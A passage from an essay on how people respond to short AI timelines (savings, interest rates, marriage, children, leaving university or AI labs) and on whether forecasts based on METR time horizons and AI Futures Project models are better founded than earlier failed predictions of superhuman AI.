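Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, carries on as normal for reasons that have little to do with probability. She describes living in both a "Slow World", where there is always next year, and a "Fast World", where only a few years are left. She admits that staying in the Slow World is a form of denial. But she finds that believing in an imminent Singularity makes her friends' engagements and bereavements matter less to her, and she worries that people who think time is short will spend money they later miss or overlook longer-term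 opportunities. Denial would be a bad way to form a forecast, but it has some merit as a guard against rash decisions, because most of the ones she lists are hard to undo.

### What interest rates imply

If the people who have stopped saving are right, most of the world's lenders are making a mistake. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed this point in 2023. As James Miller had also argued, people who expect to be much richer soon will lend only at very high interest, and so will people who expect to be dead. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

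*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth in people's spending, *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. Take *ρ* as 1% and *γ* as 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, it would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 50% chance of extinction over ten years, *δ* would be about 7% and the rate about 10%.

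At the time, the United States government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation. The economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, for decades. Anyone who was sure investors were wrong could try to profit by betting against long-term bonds. A household can make much the same bet with a large fixed-rate mortgage, which is close to what Adams had in mind in 2001.

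John Clark made a version of the argument in *Economics during the run up to the Singularity* (Clark, 2026), which he posted on 2 February 2026 to ExI Chat, the email list that succeeded the Extropians list. He wrote that someone who knew they would be a billionaire or dead in five years would not bother to save $100, and would probably try to borrow "to live it up". He predicted that interest rates would go "way way up" once enough people believed this. He agreed that bond yields had not surged, but took this to mean that investors had not yet noticed the Singularity. He expected them to notice before long because of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

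Clark called people "foolish" if they saved to get through the Singularity, because a bank balance won't help them if it goes badly. He is right about extinction, but savings would help in a milder disaster, such as losing a job. Later in the same message, he wrote that a middle manager who expects an AI agent to take over the job by 2028 might think it wise to stop spending and hoard cash, which is also saving to get through the Singularity. Clark did not say what he does with his own money.

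His middle manager is also a problem for the interest-rate argument. If many workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which pushes rates down, so low rates could mean that people expect AI to change a great deal. In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models and stay lower for weeks. Under the simple model, this would mean that investors expected less growth, or a smaller chance of paradise or extinction, but yields might also fall because people fear for their wages.

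Another reply is that investors who see disaster coming can't easily profit from it, because they couldn't collect on a bet after the world ended. A bet against bonds pays only if other investors change their minds before then, and it may lose money every year until they do. So a few well-informed people may be unable to move the market. Ordinary interest rates are still good evidence that most investors don't expect a Singularity within a few years, but weaker evidence that they have thought carefully about it.

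### Marriage and children

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI taking over the world, has written in favour of marrying despite short timelines. In *Til death or the Singularity*, she expects AI agents to surpass the best humans in every field within seven or eight years. At 31, she gives herself a one in six chance of dying because of AI before she turns 40.

Cotra had startled readers by writing that a marriage begun today would probably last about ten years. The figure is so low mainly because she thinks vows should run "until death or the Singularity". A couple who could stop ageing, copy their minds or redesign their personalities would have to decide again whether to stay together, though she suggests they could promise each other fifty years of experience first. Her odds of dying matter less, since one in six over nine years is about 2% a year, and a marriage that faced only that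 risk would last 50 years on average.

In 2002 Yudkowsky said that ten or twenty years without marrying is a small sacrifice for someone who will live almost forever. Cotra expects a similar future but values the years before it more, and compares marrying now to marrying before going to war. Her approach is much safer if the forecast is wrong, because the couple are still married, whereas someone who waited twenty years can't get those years back.

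Deciding not to have a child carries the same danger. A parent on the Effective Altruism Forum reported putting plans for a second child on hold indefinitely after their AI timelines shortened sharply in 2020. Both parents really wanted the child and could have had one by the time of the post. The writer had also started spending two thirds of their time in San Francisco while their spouse and first child lived in Boston. In 2019, when the writer expected advanced AI to be 30 years away, they would probably have settled in Boston, even if their work suffered somewhat. A child born in 2021 would now be about five. The forecast may still come true, but a couple who wait until it proves wrong may no longer be able to have a child.

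People sometimes disagree about having children because they disagree about AI. One LessWrong writer had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one, but he expected AI to prevent it because he thought everyone would more likely than not be dead within 20 years. A reader told him that he could raise a family and simply didn't want to. Asked for her numbers, she gave a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its arrival. That implies a risk of at most 0.05% over the next 20 years, a thousandth of his estimate.

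Others disagreed about whether a short life is worth starting, which no forecast can settle. The reader pointed out that about half of all children in history died before 15, so if a 50% risk of early death were a reason not to have children, almost nobody in the past should have had any. An opponent replied that those parents hoped their children would grow up, and that it is wrong to create someone you expect to die young. A third person said they would still have wanted to be born even if their parents had known their child would die at ten.

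Some people with short timelines still have children or plan to. In the LessWrong thread from about 2022, a young doctor in India who thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties wrote that he fully intended to marry and have children, even if they did not live past childhood. The father of a two-year-old wrote that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved the two years he had spent with his son.

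### Leaving university

Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University in the autumn of 2022, after two years of studying mathematics and computer science. By May 2023 he was working at the Center for AI Safety and told Marketplace that he did not expect to go back. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to work on safety while the job still existed and he could help prevent a catastrophe. An officemate had left a computer science degree at Stanford for similar reasons.

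Clymer's forecast was only a modest reason to leave university, since two more years there would have taken a tenth of those two decades. If he expected the decisive period to last four years, finishing his degree would take half of it. But he also already had a job in the field, which most students don't, and a gap year let him test the decision before making it permanent. He later worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, so the missing diploma does not seem to have kept him out of the field, though it might matter more if he wanted to work elsewhere.

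Younger people have less to guide them. In a LessWrong discussion about growing up with AI, a 15-year-old asked whether to study for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. A 51-year-old part-time professor told the original essay's young author that he was extremely likely to reach his thirties and forties, and would probably live past 100. The professor recommended choosing courses carefully but still going to lectures, because people who skip the foundations of a subject can think they understand it when they don't. A reader asked him what probability he meant by "extremely likely", which would have helped the students more than the reassurance.

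Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, told Marketplace that they were not saving for their children's college education and were taking an extra, very expensive holiday instead. Sharon had not returned to office work because she no longer saw the point. Not saving for college is less risky than neglecting a pension, because their children can borrow for college if the couple are wrong.

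The Indian doctor planned around the order in which he expected machines to take over medical work. He thought patients would still want human contact, so he considered psychiatry safer than radiology or surgery. He ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years. He also wanted to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years, because he doubted that India could afford to support people whose jobs had disappeared. Most of this plan would be useful to a young doctor even if AI progress stalled.

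### Joining and leaving AI companies

The same thread includes a physicist who was moving from particle physics to AI safety, partly for altruistic reasons and partly because he did not want himself and his friends to die. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said he had at first decided only to leave, because he could not be part of it any more.

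According to Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an interview for Axios, Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Its shares vest (become the employee's property) after six, so he gave up all his equity in the company. Neither he nor Mills put a value on it. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he still has a financial interest in one of the companies he accused.

Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. On that timetable, waiting two months for the shares would have used up about an eighth of the time left. The shares would also be worth much less to him after a catastrophe, though if he is wrong and Anthropic prospers, he may have given up a fortune. He pointed out that he no longer has anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, which probably made his warning more persuasive.

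Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He has not resigned. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves. The two men disagree less about the forecast than about whether working at an AI company makes a catastrophe more or less likely. In 2002, Fabulich was also unsure whether his own efforts helped or hurt, and a more accurate predicted date for the singularity would not have settled the question for any of the three.

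One person in the LessWrong discussion about growing up with AI, now in their forties, had been a Singularity activist in their twenties. They later took a machine-learning job at Google, and within about three months they were sure that almost nobody there was secretly working on the Singularity. They wrote that many activists from the 2000s had burned out, and that they had avoided burnout themselves by never trying very hard and helping only when it was easy and fun. They asked the young author whether he could keep up his pace. He answered that he had a high capacity for work and had already planned what to give up if he burned out.

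## Whether today's forecasts are better founded

Jacob Coxon thinks AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. In 2001, Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that, with enough funding, AI might overtake people within a decade. People in these circles have been predicting near dates for about thirty years, and superhuman AI has not arrived by any of the dates that have passed so far. This record is an argument for giving their next date less weight.

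Armstrong and colleagues offer broader evidence for the argument. They found that AI predictions were not converging on any date, and that experts' dates looked no different from other people's. Their account of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, shows that good credentials don't guarantee a good forecast. The organisers' proposal was very inaccurate, yet Armstrong and colleagues think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field, came much closer to the truth.

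The track record is incomplete, because the period Vinge predicted doesn't end until 2030. It is also a record of particular people's predictions. Garfinkel's criticism concerned Yudkowsky's habits of judgement, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the most prominent forecasters today, made none of the failed predictions described so far. But they could still be repeating an old mistake, so the basis for their dates matters.

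### An old calculation with new inputs

In the 1990s, Krieger and colleagues reached their date by counting how many times computing power would have to double for a processor to match a brain. Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's dates depended on programs that nobody had finished. The main reply to people who doubt today's forecasts because of the track record of earlier ones is that forecasters can now measure what working systems do.

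Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple model that works much like the old calculation. It starts with how much faster AI lets software engineers work. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was twice as fast, so the extra speed was 1. He thought it was doubling every five months. He also thought that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the speed-up reached 20, which makes the extra speed 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes

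log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

That gives roughly May 2028. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Starting from 1.04 takes 8.9 doublings and gives spring 2030, so even a huge disagreement about how useful AI is today moves the date by only two years. The doubling time matters more. If it is twelve months instead of five, even Kokotajlo's own starting point gives late 2030.

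These inputs are better than a count of neurons, because they concern programs that people use every day. But Kokotajlo chose the 20 himself, and the doubling time draws on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up. The group acknowledges that the employees probably overestimate it.

### What METR measures

METR's time horizons are a firmer input. METR gives AI agents about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results:

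chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the AI can run.

In January, METR (2026) estimated this horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Nobody on the Extropians list had a comparable series of measurements.

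METR itself has published many of the reasons for caution. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that a modelling mistake had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks were excluded. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. By May, the models were nearly too capable for the test to measure, and METR now warns on its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

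A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable enough to work unsupervised. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data, the horizon for Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours at a 50% success rate to about 70 minutes at 80%.

In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. This is fairly reassuring for forecasts, because if every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend reaches any given length only one doubling later, which is a matter of months.

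Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, but above this range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the growth in time horizons after GPT-4 was easier to achieve than it looked, but the same is not true of the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

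### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which is not true of most jobs. AI companies also train their models most effectively on this kind of work. Progress on the test may therefore overstate progress on other work.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), checkable skills kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

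OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). The figures are self-reported, and people remained central to the work.

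In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that real research is far messier than the benchmarks and that the gap is widening. On OpenAI's figures, AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take roughly three hours, whereas on METR's test it has reached the limit of what the test can measure, 16 hours. Naam also finds that the length of task AI can complete with 80% success, on OpenAI's figures, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

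If Naam is right only about the current level, the dates hardly change. With a horizon that doubles every four months, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours) in 14 months starting from 16 hours, or 23 months starting from 3 hours. But if the horizon on real work doubles only once a year, getting there from 3 hours would take nearly six years. Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more, although four months is a short period on which to base a trend. OpenAI's success rates at 50% reliability or below were still rising quickly.

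### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky all expected machines to design better machines, which no machine could do at the time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this has begun. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

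The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at up to twelvefold, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as investors once had to trust Goertzel's, although METR was not selling the product.

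Even a real doubling would not establish that an intelligence explosion has started. In a simple model, people alone produce one unit of progress a year, and AI adds *r* units for every unit of total progress. Total progress *x* is then

*x* = 1 + *rx*, so *x* = 1/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, progress settles at twice its old speed. It keeps accelerating only if *r* reaches 1. Whether *r* can reach 1 depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is an old question of Robin Hanson's.

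Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same distinction. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. More research labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computers for experiments. This counts against the strongest version of that objection, though the shortage could still appear later. Hanson's question remains open, but there is now some data on it.

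### How far apart the dates are

Lifland's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. By early 2026 he expected an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, in early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date forward to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028.

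They gave reasons for the change, including METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, so a forecast built on measurements can still depend on the forecaster's impressions.

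In August, three methods of estimating the date gave similar answers, and the group judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

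METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks people who revised their views sharply should have done so months earlier. He reports that Kokotajlo had given such a rapid acceleration only about a 4% chance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Unlike the early dates for superhuman AI, informed people's recent forecasts have sometimes been too cautious as well as too bold.

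Many AI researchers have expected a much longer wait. In large surveys up to 2023, they typically gave even odds that machines would do every task better than human workers by around the middle of the century. Members of the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance that a similarly demanding milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, will arrive before 2028. The surveys came before METR's report on Anthropic, so some of those researchers may now expect such machines sooner, but they would have to bring their dates forward by about two decades to agree with the project's members.

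### How large the discount should be

The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how failed dates should affect a forecast. Suppose that, before hearing any forecasts, a woman gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. A forecaster then tells her it will. If he is reliable, he says this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so his forecast multiplies her odds by four, to 1 to 1, and raises her estimate to 50%.

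Now she learns that he has made the same prediction three times before and been wrong each time. She had thought it equally likely that he was reliable or that he always says "within ten years". A reliable forecaster would have a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of being wrong three times in a row, while someone who always says "within ten years" would be certain to make those mistakes. The chance that he is reliable therefore falls from 50% to under 1%, so she gives his forecast almost no weight and goes back to 20%.

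Then she sees new measurements that do not depend on him. Their strength as evidence is how many times more likely she would be to see them if AGI were coming within ten years than if it were not.

| New evidence | Her estimate if she trusts the forecaster | Her estimate after his three failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Weak (1.5 times as likely) | 60% | 27% |
| Moderate (3 times) | 75% | 43% |
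| Strong (20 times) | 95% | 83% |

His record lowers her estimate by 33 percentage points if the evidence is weak, but by only 12 if it is strong. If she counts the three failures as one, because forecasters copied their dates from each other, the figures in the last column rise only to 29% for weak evidence and 85% for strong evidence.

The forecaster's failures never take her estimate below 20%, because they are evidence about him and not about AI. They would be evidence against AGI itself if his theory had predicted success by now, like the earlier theory that implied an 80% chance by 2015.

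People mostly disagree about which row describes the present. Anyone would expect rapid progress on checkable tasks if AGI were close, but it could also happen if AI needed another thirty years to master judgement and messy work. Someone who takes Naam's view might call the evidence moderate, while Kokotajlo would call it strong. The table also applies only if the measurements are independent of the forecaster. METR's horizons mostly are, but converting a horizon into a date still depends on the judgement of people like Kokotajlo, so their record matters for that step.
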